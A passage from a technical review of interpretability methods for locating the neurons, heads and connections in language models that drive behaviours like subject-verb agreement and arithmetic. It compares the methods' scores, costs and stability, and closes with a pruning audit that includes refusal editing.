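Splitting the blocks into neurons largely removes the problem. On four additional arithmetic tasks in Llama, input-times-gradient had a CPR of 0.14 when the units were heads and whole blocks, below that of a random ranking. When the units were heads and single neurons, each counted separately at every token, its CPR was between 1.13 and 1.74. A block's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' activations, so its input-times-gradient score is the sum of the neurons' scores. If the neurons' errors mostly have the same sign, as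 Zhang, Zheng and Wang found for many components, they add up in the block's score but barely change the order of the neurons.

### Single neurons

MIB itself ranks only components and connections, so Arora and colleagues added tests for single MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four patterns of subject-verb agreement and four arithmetic tasks, such as adding hours or months, and treated each neuron at each token as a separate unit. The methods had similar budgets of up to 5,000 backward passes. The ten-step path average therefore used 500 examples, while input-times-gradient could use ten times as many. These are the average test results:

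| Method | CPR, all eight tasks | Compactness, agreement | Compactness, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Input-times-gradient | 1.49 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Node Pruning | 2.85 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| DBM | 4.76 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, uniform budgets | 6.22 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, log-uniform budgets | 3.90 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

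For agreement, a single gradient finds small sets nearly as well as any other method, and about as well as Matryoshka Attribution with uniform budgets. For arithmetic, averaging gradients along a path raises compactness from 0.34 to 0.52 but does not improve CPR. Switching to log-uniform budgets makes Matryoshka Attribution slightly more compact than integrated gradients on both kinds of task, but lowers its CPR by more than a third.

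These results suggest that how much extra gradients help depends on the behaviour. Arithmetic may involve more saturation or more interaction between neurons than choosing a verb form, but the comparison doesn't show which. It also doesn't show that single-gradient scores are useless for neurons in general, even though they did poorly on whole blocks.

### Masks trained at one size

DBM and Node Pruning have the lowest compactness of any real method in the neuron table, below input-times-gradient, even though both train for thousands of steps. Arora and colleagues trained each with one fixed sparsity penalty strength or one target. For heads and blocks, however, both mask learners are well ahead of input-times-gradient in the first table.

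A likely reason is that training a mask for one size only separates the units to keep from those to remove. Node Pruning's target for neurons was to switch off 90%. This training does not determine which of the remaining 10% matter most, but the evaluation tests the top 1% or 0.1%. The low score is therefore a fair measure of how well such a mask ranks units, but it is less informative about how good the mask is at the size it was trained for.

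A fairer test trains a separate mask for each size. Arora and colleagues did this for heads and blocks, running each method at six to nine levels of sparsity. At each evaluation point, they used a run whose set was small enough to fit. The sweep improved both CPR and compactness. On the test set, it reduced Matryoshka Attribution's lead in CPR from 0.59 to 0.21 over DBM and from 0.44 to 0.21 over Node Pruning. Matryoshka Attribution still scored higher than DBM on all twelve pairs and higher than Node Pruning on ten of them.

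Eight runs of 3,000 steps take 24,000 backward passes in total, compared with 500 for one run of Matryoshka Attribution. Arora and colleagues put the difference at about fifty-fold. A researcher who needs a set of only one size can skip the sweep if they already know which penalty produces that size.

### What the methods cost

Testing every unit by actually replacing it takes 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes per task for heads and blocks. This method also selects worse sets than Matryoshka Attribution, with a CPR 0.92 lower even in its better direction. Measuring the exact effect of each unit on its own still misses interactions between units.

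Among gradient-based methods, the number of passes depends largely on how many examples the researcher uses. Matryoshka Attribution took fewer passes than ten-step integrated gradients for heads and blocks, and about the same number for neurons, so it has no great disadvantage in computation once someone has found good settings. Arora and colleagues had to tune its learning rate and, for neurons, the optimiser's $\epsilon$. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists the sparsity weight, the learning rate and the starting mask as settings that come with learning masks over connections.

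*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit searches, recommends EAP-IG as its default. This is reasonable on these figures because EAP-IG has few settings and gives compact sets of connections. For neurons, the corresponding choice is integrated gradients, or a single gradient if the behaviour is as simple as agreement.

### About a hundred neurons for agreement

The methods can find very small sets. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues ranked MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on 300 sentence pairs for each of the four agreement patterns and tested the selections on 40 other pairs. They found that about 100 neurons were enough to control the verb. This is about 0.02% of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons, and less if each neuron counts separately at every token. The smallest set in MIB's grid, at 0.1%, would contain about 460 neurons, so finding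 a set of only 100 does not raise a method's CPR score.

Relevance patching (RelP) needed about 200 neurons to reach near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. It makes one backward pass, but treats attention weights, the scaling factor in layer normalisation and the gate inside each neuron's activation function as constants, and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals. RelP did better than ten-step integrated gradients in almost all of the comparisons, using a tenth of the passes per example. Neurons also kept their advantage over the MLP block's outputs when the scores used a reference of zero, which requires no partner sentences.

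It is less clear that RelP is better in general. The same paper calls it the best attribution method on MIB, but in the later Matryoshka study it scored a CPR of 0.72 for heads and blocks, compared with 1.30 for ten-step integrated gradients. The number of steps may explain part of the disagreement, because integrated gradients with five steps scored 0.82 in that study. The neuron experiments also replaced the values of switched-off neurons with their averages, while MIB uses values from partner sentences.

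### Masks at several levels at once

Haider and colleagues' multi-granular node pruning trains masks for whole attention and MLP blocks, attention heads, and single neurons in one run. Here "neuron" includes the coordinates of a block's output and of the hidden MLP layer. GPT-2 small, which has 124.5 million parameters, needs 55,465 masks. The sparsity penalty is strongest for hidden MLP neurons (weight 5) and weakest for whole MLP blocks (weight 0.1). A strong penalty on blocks could remove them too early, and removing a block by mistake does far more damage than removing a neuron.

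Haider and colleagues tested the method on indirect objects, on gendered pronouns such as "he" after "Evan", and on choosing an end year later than a given start year. The first two tasks use a logit difference and the third a difference in probability:

| | Indirect object | Pronouns | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks kept, of 12 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Attention heads kept, of 144 | 21 | 37 | 28 |
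| Hidden MLP neurons kept, of 36,864 | 24,564 | 1,333 | 4,570 |
| Behaviour metric, full model | 3.18 | 2.62 | 0.371 |
| Behaviour metric, selected set | 3.20 | 2.62 | 0.391 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full model | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.006 |

The neuron count for the name task is the sum of the paper's layer-by-layer results. The paper's summary gives 12,300 as the number of neurons kept, but that is the number removed. Two-thirds of the hidden neurons are kept for this task, so the set includes few attention heads but most of the hidden neurons.

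All three sets preserve the behaviour metric almost exactly. On the name task, Edge Pruning kept 41 heads, with a lower divergence of 0.36. Attribution patching of connections kept 116, with a divergence of 2.45 and a logit difference that favoured the wrong name. On pronouns, attribution patching had a lower divergence than the new method (0.15 against 0.49), but it kept 106 heads. These comparisons have limited value because the two older methods are designed to remove connections rather than whole heads.

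Even the smallest of these sets has over a thousand neurons, even though the model is much smaller than Llama. One reason could be that the training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the mask must also keep neurons that affect words other than "he" and "she". A search based on a logit difference can leave out those neurons.

The method saves memory but needs many passes through the training data. It used 6.3 GB for a batch of 32 examples, compared with 33.4 GB for Edge Pruning and 72.8 GB for attribution patching of connections, both of which store every component's output separately. Training went through 150 to 200 examples 200 to 500 times, for a total of 30,000 to 100,000 example passes. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their masks show which units matter but not which units pass information to each other.

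### Does a learned mask win because it trains for the test?

Matryoshka Attribution trains on the logit difference of a partly masked network, and CPR is an average of that same quantity. This overlap could explain why it performs best on CPR. Gradient scores also use the logit difference, but they don't take the gradient in the partly masked networks used in the evaluation.

The test uses new data, which is part of the answer. The rankings come from the training set, and the leaderboard's private examples include unseen names, so the method can't have merely memorised which units suit particular sentences. New data doesn't meet the objection itself, which is about the metric and would apply to any number of new sentences.

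A better check is to train on something else. Arora and colleagues trained the method with five different losses on ten tasks, with heads and blocks as the units. The last row gives the average for integrated gradients on the same tasks:

| Training loss | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| Cross-entropy of the right answer | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| Smoothed accuracy | 1.19 | 0.53 |
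| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| CMD | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| None (integrated gradients) | 1.17 | 0.50 |

The objection is right about CPR. When Matryoshka Attribution is trained on the divergence instead of the logit difference, its CPR score falls from far above that of integrated gradients to below it. A score near 1 is not a failure, since a set that reproduces the behaviour without exaggerating it would earn that score. But the drop does mean that much of the method's lead on the leaderboard comes from training on the leaderboard's own metric. Compactness hardly depends on the loss, so the method's small advantage on that measure does not come from training for CPR. This experiment covered only heads and blocks, so whether the same is true for single neurons is unknown.

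Rankings also transfer between related tasks. On Llama, Arora and colleagues took the ranking of heads and blocks learned for one task and tested it on another. Transfer was strong between MIB's subtraction task and the added tasks on addition and months, and the same two attention heads ranked highly in all of them. This would be unlikely if the method merely exploited peculiarities of one task's sentences. But transfer is weaker evidence about the metric, because answers are scored the same way in the source and target tasks.

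Which mask does better also depends on whether the evaluation keeps or replaces the top-ranked units. The default training keeps them and replaces the rest, as MIB's evaluation does. When Arora and colleagues replaced the top-ranked units instead, a mask trained that way did better. A high CPR therefore indicates that the units are sufficient for the behaviour, and a researcher who wants to remove the behaviour should train the mask by replacing the top-ranked units.

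The strongest evidence that does not rely on these scores comes from the four added arithmetic tasks. Feucht and colleagues had already used interventions to identify neurons in layer 18 of Llama that help compute the answers. With plain gradient descent or a large $\epsilon$ in the Adam optimiser, Matryoshka Attribution found these neurons at least as well as integrated gradients did. With the usual tiny $\epsilon$, it did no better than chance. Node Pruning and DBM also did no better than chance, even though DBM's average CPR on those tasks was 3.48, about three times that of integrated gradients.

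## How much does the selection change with the data, the seed or the settings?

A one-shot score involves no random choices, so it gives the same ranking every time for the same model, examples, behaviour metric and reference value. A new sample of sentences can change which units are selected, and a trained mask can change even when the sentences stay the same. Researchers have measured these changes mainly for connections between components (edges), and much less for single neurons. The changes are large for edges chosen by averaged gradients, although part of the effect comes from the small size of the selected sets and the way researchers measure overlap.

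### Where the variation comes from

Every procedure depends on the examples, the behaviour metric and the reference value. Each also has choices of its own:

| Procedure | What else can change the result |
|---|---|
| One-shot score | How scores are combined across examples |
| Path average | The path, the number of points on it, and the random draw if the points are random |
| Iterative re-scoring | The number of rounds, the share removed in each, and any new examples used between rounds |
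| Mask optimisation | The starting masks, the penalty or target, the learning rate, the optimiser, the length of training and the random seed |

The random seed affects a mask learner throughout training. At every step, hard-concrete gates draw new random numbers, and Matryoshka Attribution draws a new budget and a new pair of inputs. An early difference can also grow because each unit's gradient depends on which other units are on, so chance can decide which of two backup units is kept.

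Sampling affects the selection in all four procedures, especially for units near the cut-off. Suppose two units have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and only one can stay. If each unit's score varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation equal to its mean, averaging over 100 sentences ranks the two wrongly about 36% of the time. With 1,000 sentences this falls to 13%, and with 10,000 it almost never happens. Units near the cut-off can therefore enter or leave the selection even when each average is fairly precise.

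Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation between inputs for the connections of GPT-2 small. When they computed each connection's exact effect by patching it, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With attribution patching of connections (EAP), which estimates the same effect from one gradient, it often exceeded the mean. If exact patching halved the standard deviation in the example above, the chance of a wrong order with 100 sentences would fall from 36% to 23%.

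### What an overlap of 0.56 means

The usual measure of agreement between two selections is the Jaccard index. For two sets of $k$ units that have $s$ units in common, it is

$$J=\frac{s}{2k-s}.$$

Take the 18 neurons that Yao and colleagues found for agreement in pythia-1b, and suppose that a second search replaced some of them:

| Neurons in both sets, of 18 | Share in common | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
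| 17 | 94% | 0.89 |
| 15 | 83% | 0.71 |
| 13 | 72% | 0.57 |
| 9 | 50% | 0.33 |

The index falls quickly because each replacement removes a unit from the overlap and adds one to the union. An index of 0.56 means that the two sets share about 72% of their members.

The Jaccard index also depends on the sizes of the sets. A set of 9 neurons that lies entirely inside a set of 18 has an index of only 0.5, although the two results are consistent. The index expected by chance depends on how many neurons are selected. Two random halves of a network have an index of about 0.33, while two random sets of 18 neurons out of 131,072 would almost certainly have no neurons in common.

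### Resampling the sentences

Méloux and colleagues tested how far the selected connections depend on the data in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the version of that Llama model trained to follow instructions. Their tasks were subject-verb agreement, completing a sentence with the right name, and choosing a later year. For each task they drew 100 datasets from the original one by bootstrap resampling, which picks examples at random and allows repeats. They ran the whole search on each dataset with EAP-IG, the version of attribution patching that averages gradients over blended inputs, and compared every pair of results. They also tried new datasets from the same source and paraphrased prompts. These are the average Jaccard indices:

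| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not run |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not run |
| | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not run |
| Right name | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
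| | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The index averages 0.561 overall under bootstrap resampling, 0.790 across new datasets and 0.799 across paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index under bootstrap resampling exceeds 0.8. Only the agreement task in GPT-2 small meets that threshold, because the search returned the same set every time. Without that case, the bootstrap average would be 0.50.

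New datasets gave more stable results than resamples of the old one. This is odd, because a bootstrap resample is meant to imitate a fresh sample of the same size, so the two should vary by similar amounts. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. But the quality of the circuits also differed between the tests. For the name task in Llama-3.2-1B, the selected connections gave a different output from the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap test and 15% in the test with new datasets. The two tests therefore probably differed in more than how they drew examples, perhaps in the size or variety of the datasets, which makes the gap between 0.56 and 0.79 hard to interpret.

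Méloux and colleagues also conclude that stability gets worse in larger models. In the table's comparable results, the bootstrap index is lower in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, which has about a tenth as many parameters. However, the comparison covers only two tasks, and the two model families differ in design and training data as well as size. Training the model to follow instructions had little consistent effect on stability.

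Some of the low values may also be due to very small sets. In a separate comparison of settings, the sets for the name task in the Instruct model had between 3 and 12 connections. With seven connections in each set, replacing one lowers the index to 0.75, and replacing two lowers it to 0.56. The bootstrap average of 0.34 for that task would mean that two sets of seven shared between three and four connections. That is still poor agreement, but it comes from a few connections near the cut-off being included or left out, rather than from a large change in the ranking.

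### Changing the settings

With the data held fixed, Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations of the search in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For agreement, their reference set was the 25 connections that EAP-IG chose with contrasting inputs and summed scores. The number of connections each other set shares with it follows from the set's size and its Jaccard index:

| Change from the reference configuration | Connections chosen | Also in the reference set | Jaccard index |
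|---|---|---|---|
| Averages as reference values | 24 | 24 | 0.96 |
| Separate averages for each token position | 22 | 21 | 0.81 |
| Median score instead of the sum | 21 | 21 | 0.84 |
| Gradients at the two ends of the path only | 16 | 15 | 0.58 |
| One gradient at the intact network (EAP) | 18 | 15 | 0.54 |
| Path through internal activations instead of inputs | 24 | 17 | 0.53 |

The fifth row directly compares a single gradient with a path average, EAP-IG. EAP-IG kept 15 of the 18 connections that the single gradient kept. The index is only 0.54 mainly because EAP-IG kept more connections. The two scores therefore mostly pick out the same connections, although one model and one dataset can't show how general this is.

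The selection changed more on the other tasks. For the later-year task, the reference set, computed with averages as reference values, had 28 connections. Switching to contrasting inputs gave 16 connections, all in the reference set. Making that switch and also replacing the sum with the median gave 10, of which only 3 were in the reference set, for an index of 0.09. For the name task, taking gradients only at the two ends of the path gave nine connections, one of which was among the six in the reference set. Méloux and colleagues infer that the variants of EAP do not converge on the same circuit, which fits the results on these two tasks.

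Few connections are selected consistently when many settings change at once. Across 330 sets for the later-year task in GPT-2 small, 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared at least once. Only 44 appeared in at least half of the sets and four in more than 80%, and none appeared in all of them. Nearly 99% of the connections never appeared, so the searches are far from random. But a claim that one particular connection belongs to the circuit usually depends on the settings.

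The contrasting input is one of the settings that can change the selection. In another test on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues made the contrasting inputs by adding random noise to the numerical representations of the tokens, varying the amount from 0.01 to 5. The selected connections changed with the amount of noise, and agreement between repeated searches was most erratic at around 0.2. Some of this change is legitimate, because a different amount of noise means a different comparison. It becomes a problem when a paper reports the result for one amount as the circuit for the task.

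### Conductance and mixed templates

Part of the instability under resampling may come from an easily fixed flaw in EAP-IG. As described earlier, EAP-IG gives every gradient on the path the same weight, even where the activation isn't changing. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) correct the weights by replacing the formula with conductance. Their method, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), needs the same number of gradients as EAP-IG. They prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance ranks the branches by the size of their true patching effects, whereas the EAP-IG formula may not. For instance, the neuron in the earlier example stays at 0 for half the path, and then its squared activation adds 1 to the metric. EAP-IG scores it 0.5, below a second neuron with a steady effect of 0.7. Conductance ranks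 them correctly, with scores of 1 and 0.7.

Wu and colleagues tested stability by drawing four samples of 1,000 from about 10,000 examples per task. They used each sample to search for connections in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, on the same three kinds of task, and computed the Jaccard index for all six pairs of results. CEAP's sets overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and reproduced the behaviour about equally well. The second result matters because a method could gain stability by always choosing the same irrelevant connections. However, four samples are few, and the six pairs are not independent. The improvement in stability is also modest and leaves much of the variation in place.

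Wu and colleagues ran that test separately for each template, the fixed sentence frame into which a dataset's generator inserts different words. They had found that the selected connections depend heavily on the template. When they selected connections for 1,000 individual agreement sentences in GPT-2 small, built from several templates, the sentences fell into two clear groups. The connections selected for sentences in the same group overlapped substantially, while those selected for sentences in different groups had almost nothing in common. The selection also depended on the template in the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M.

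Averaging scores over a mixture of templates can make the selection depend on the mixture. Suppose two templates are equally common, and connection A scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while connection B scores the reverse. In a random sample of 100 sentences, the number from the first template typically differs from 50 by about five. A ranks first if more than 50 sentences come from the first template, and B ranks first if fewer do. Keeping only one connection would therefore select A or B more or less at random, even though each scores consistently on its own template. A larger sample wouldn't settle the order, because their true average scores are equal.

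This seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. The difference may be because they compared averages over whole datasets, which can stay similar if each dataset contains a similar mixture, while Wu and colleagues compared individual sentences. Comparing individual sentences is the better guide to whether a set found on one sentence frame will apply to another. Wu and colleagues also argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be infeasible, since nobody can list every way of phrasing it. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that researchers should report results by template and should not assume that an average describes any one template. Training models to be sparse, which should encourage them to reuse one compact circuit, did not clearly solve the problem.

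### Using paraphrases to cancel noise

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, treat variation between paraphrases as noise to remove. Their spectral method ranks attention heads and the two weight matrices of each MLP block, and it needs no contrasting inputs. It works in three stages:

1. Write five paraphrases of each of 100 sentences, compute the gradient of the task loss for every weight, and average the gradients over the paraphrases.
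2. Within each layer, and separately for attention and MLP weights, use a singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in these averaged gradients.
3. Score each head or matrix by its share of those directions, adjusted for its size, and multiply by how closely the gradients of different sentences agree in that layer.

Zhang and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with 26 attention heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand for the name task in GPT-2 small. They used average precision, which is 1 if all 26 heads come first and about 0.18 for a random order. With 2 to 15 paraphrases per sentence, the score stayed between 0.65 and 0.68, and its standard deviation over three seeds was at most 0.033. The share of correct heads in the top ten fell from 97% with two paraphrases to 87% with fifteen.

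These figures show that accuracy is consistent across runs, but the selected set could still change. If one run finds a correct head and misses another, and the next run does the reverse, average precision can stay the same. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much the sets from repeated runs overlap, so their results don't show that the spectral method is more stable than EAP-IG. The spectral method was also less accurate on this task, scoring 0.694 in the main comparison, while the versions of EAP scored between 0.86 and 0.89.

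Their preliminary checks are relevant to single-gradient scores, because SNIP multiplies the same kind of weight gradient by the weight. For one agreement dataset, the gradients of two paraphrases of a sentence were on average only 19% as far apart as the gradients of two different sentences. The figure was 57% for the name task and 81% for naming the colour of an object. The signs of the gradients were also fairly consistent. On a scale where 1 means that all five paraphrases give a weight's gradient the same sign and random signs would average 0.375, agreement scored 0.74 and the name task 0.62. This suggests that a gradient score for agreement changes less with wording than one for the other two tasks. But part of the difference may come from milder paraphrasing, because the agreement paraphrases kept the original clause intact inside a longer sentence, such as "The novel records that...",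 while those for the other two tasks reordered or reworded the clauses themselves. The check also covers all weights, most of which no search would select.

### Learned masks and other searches

There is less evidence on learned masks, and it is less direct. In the introduction to Matryoshka Attribution, Arora and colleagues say that earlier mask learners were prone to unstable training and needed much tuning. They say their own method works with a wide range of learning rates when the units are attention heads and MLP blocks. That claim is about performance, and two learning rates could score equally well while selecting different units.

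Comparing DBM and Node Pruning masks trained separately at each level of sparsity comes closer to testing whether the same units are selected. Between 90% and 97% of the units in a smaller set also appeared in the larger ones, so the penalty seems to change how many units survive more than it changes their order. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, since a larger set that keeps half of all units would contain about half of any smaller set even if it were chosen at random. The comparison also varies the penalty rather than the seed, and its units are much larger than neurons.

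Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, measured how much a learned mask changes with the data. They used Edge Pruning to train a mask over the connections between weight matrices in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. At each stage of fine-tuning, they drew two random subsets, each with a fifth of the task's data, found a circuit from each, and correlated the two rankings of connections by causal effect. The correlation was much higher for the MLP matrices than for the attention matrices. Rankings were also more consistent for larger datasets and for tasks the model had already mastered.

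In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched for the connections that let two vision transformers recognise a class of object. Instead of learning a mask, they adapted the search by Conmy and colleagues, which patches connections one after another and removes those that matter little. They repeated the search 20 times for each class, with different samples of 128 images. Pairs of runs had Jaccard indices of 0.6 to 0.8, and 34.5% of the connections found appeared in at least 90% of runs. Connections that start at attention heads were the least stable. Overlap between runs rose steadily as the number of images grew from 8 to 128.

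Żukowska and colleagues attribute the imperfect overlap to redundancy, with several partly overlapping circuits able to do the same job. This is plausible because transformers do contain backup components, but the effect of sample size suggests that sampling noise explains part of the mismatch. The order of the search may also contribute. Removing one connection early changes the test for all later ones, so a small difference between two samples can grow as the search proceeds.

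None of these studies runs both a SNIP-type score and a learned mask on the same resampled data with the same units and budget, so their results can't be combined to rank the two approaches. The index of 0.56 comes from path averages over connections in language models, and the range of 0.6 to 0.8 comes from sequential patching in vision models. The containment of 90% to 97% is a different measure, applied to heads and blocks. A single-gradient score has fewer sources of variation than a trained mask, but this isn't enough to show which one changes more when the sentences change. Training on many examples could average out noise that a score from one small batch would retain, or it could amplify small early differences.

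### When the model itself changes

Fine-tuning a model can also change which units matter, even if the data and settings of the search stay fixed. This affects methods that first locate the important parts of a network and then train only those parts. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their two models for ten passes through the data, searching for the circuit 20 times per pass. Write $I_e$ for the causal effect of connection $e$ before fine-tuning and $I_e'$ for its effect afterwards. They measure the shift by

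$$D=\sum_e |I_e-I_e'| ,$$

and rescale it to make tasks comparable.

The circuits shifted substantially on all five target tasks, including a gender task that the model already answered with more than 85% accuracy. They also shifted in a test where the model began at 100%. Attention matrices shifted considerably more than MLP matrices. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found before training is a poor guide to where the behaviour will be afterwards, and that freezing everything outside it can prevent the network from finding a better arrangement. They think methods that locate first and train second have seemed to work mainly because researchers applied them to factual knowledge, which depends more on the relatively stable MLP blocks.

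The distance $D$ does not by itself show that the selected set has changed. Suppose two connections have effects of 3 and 1. The distance is 4 whether fine-tuning doubles both effects or swaps them, but only the swap changes the ranking. Some of the distance will also reflect noise in the search, since two masks trained on the same model would rarely give identical effects. The movement of attention circuits is especially hard to separate from this noise, because the attention rankings were also the less consistent ones when only the data changed.

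The stability of the MLP matrices is an encouraging sign that a list of MLP neurons could be reused after fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence about individual neurons. Each matrix in these models contains weights for thousands of neurons, so its total effect could stay constant while the neurons responsible for it changed.

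## Does a stable selection mean a correct one?

A method can produce almost the same ranking from every sample of data and still put essential units at the bottom. Two methods can also select mostly different units and both succeed, because a network may contain several sets of units that work. The amount of overlap between selections therefore does not show whether they are correct, and researchers also have to test what the selected units do.

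### Removing rows from both ends of the ranking

The most direct evidence comes from *Faithfulness to Refusal*, a July 2026 audit in which Eswar, Seth and colleagues compared seven rankings in five language models: three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Their unit is a row of a weight matrix, which computes one output number of an attention or MLP projection. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 such rows. They switched a row off by setting its weights to zero, and didn't retrain the model.

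The seven rankings are:

- Random order.
- Magnitude, the average size of the weights in the row.
- Wanda, a pruning score that multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the input it receives. Wanda normally ranks individual weights, so Eswar and colleagues add up the products over the row.
- Mean activation, the average size of the row's output.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output and passes credit backwards, dividing it at each layer among the inputs according to their contributions.
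- Integrated gradients, with 16 points on a path from zero.
- A consensus ranking, which averages each row's rank under LRP and integrated gradients.

For each ranking, Eswar and colleagues zeroed a share of the rows, starting with the least important, and measured the model's perplexity. They then did the same starting with the most important. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A value of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. A good ranking should give a low perplexity in the first test and a high one in the second, and they call the difference the validity gap.

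They also measured stability by comparing the rankings from 8 and 128 text samples. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings (1 means identical order) and the Jaccard index of their lowest 30% of rows. The intact Llama-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 10.6.

| Ranking, Llama-3.1-8B | Spearman | Jaccard | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% | Gap |
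|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | – | 762,286 | 645,432 | −116,854 |
| Magnitude | – | – | 1.05 million | 2.03 million | 0.98 million |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 0.981 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 615,995 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.934 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 790,875 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.635 | 830 | 8.32 million | 8.32 million |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.756 | 97.8 | 1.40 million | 1.40 million |
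| Consensus | 0.945 | 0.727 | 66.1 | 1.54 million | 1.54 million |

Wanda's ranking hardly changed, but zeroing the rows it ranked lowest left the model with a perplexity of 360,083. That is much worse than giving every token the same probability, which would produce a perplexity of about 128,000 because Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. Integrated gradients gave a less stable ranking, but zeroing its lowest-ranked rows did far less damage. LRP's ranking was the least stable, and it also did much better than Wanda.

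The validity gap is a poor way to compare the methods here. Wanda has a large positive gap only because removing rows from either end of its ranking ruins the model, and one ruined model scores worse than the other. LRP has the largest gap, but removing its lowest-ranked rows did much more damage than removing those that integrated gradients ranked lowest. Perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked rows distinguishes the methods better.

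Removing 30% of the rows did serious harm even with the better rankings. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell from 67% to 38% with integrated gradients and to 29% with LRP, no better than random removal (32%). With 10% of the rows removed, integrated gradients kept accuracy at 58% and perplexity at 18.3, while perplexity was 219 with LRP and about 20,000 with Wanda.

In all five models, removing 30% of rows using any ranking that used neither LRP nor integrated gradients led to at least 48 times the perplexity of using any ranking that did. But lighter pruning of Gemma-3-12B reversed the order. With 10% of its rows removed, Wanda and mean activation left perplexity at the intact value of 19.0, while LRP raised it to 36.3 and integrated gradients to 57.1. The model pruned with Wanda then collapsed at 15%, so a ranking can correctly identify the least important rows and still badly misjudge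 those slightly higher up.

The audit did not include SNIP, input-times-gradient or any learned mask, so it can't show which of those is more accurate.

### Why a wrong ranking can be stable

Wanda's score depends on the weights, which don't change with the data, and on the typical size of each input, which can be estimated from a few samples. Neither measures what later layers do with the row's output. The magnitude ranking is an extreme case because it uses no data, so new samples can never change it, yet it gave the worst result in the table. A stable ranking has low variance but can still have a large bias. Returning the same list every time it runs on the same examples is also not evidence that a one-shot score is correct.

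More data reduces variance but doesn't remove this kind of bias. When the number of samples rose from 8 to 128, integrated gradients replaced about 14% of its lowest-ranked rows, and perplexity improved from 123 to 98. Wanda replaced about 1%, and perplexity rose from about 197,000 to 360,000. Such a large change from so few rows is probably due more to how erratic perplexity becomes in a ruined model than to Wanda.

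Instability isn't a good sign either, since integrated gradients was both more stable and safer than LRP. The audit included only five rankings that use data, and one of them combines two of the others. Its results show that stability is an unreliable guide, but not that it is misleading in every case.

Agreement between methods doesn't show that a selection is correct either. Among attention rows, the Wanda and mean activation rankings had the most similar lowest 30%, with a Jaccard index of 0.91, but both failed. They agree because both depend heavily on the size of activations. LRP and integrated gradients had an index of about 0.5, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance.

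### Right layers or right rows?

A ranking can also beat random removal just by choosing suitable layers. To test this, Eswar and colleagues zeroed random rows but took the same number from each layer as the ranking had. These are the perplexities for the lowest 30%:

| | Ranking's own rows | Random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, Llama-3.1-8B | 830 | 459 |
| LRP, Qwen3-8B | 724 | 649 |
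| Integrated gradients, Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 1,301 |
| Integrated gradients, Qwen3-8B | 229 | 3,239 |

In both models, LRP chose rows within each layer slightly worse than chance, so its large advantage over ordinary random removal came from its choice of layers. Integrated gradients chose rows within the layers better than chance. Eswar and colleagues compare these controls with the consensus ranking, which scored 66.1 on Llama, and conclude that depth alone doesn't explain the consensus ranking's success. That conclusion holds for the consensus and for integrated gradients, but not for LRP.

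### Different rows, same refusals

In the audit's other experiments, Eswar and colleagues tried to make four instruction-following models refuse more harmful requests. They looked for rows that push the model towards complying with a harmful request but not with a matched harmless one. They measured behaviour as the difference between the logits of tokens that begin a refusal and those of tokens that begin a compliant answer. They then ranked the rows, with a penalty to protect those important for ordinary text, and zeroed the top-ranked ones.

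In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of hate-related requests rose from 49% to 82% with LRP and to 84% with integrated gradients. Refusals of the matched harmless requests stayed below 2%. Mean activation, one of the stable rankings, lowered refusals of the hate-related requests to 12%.

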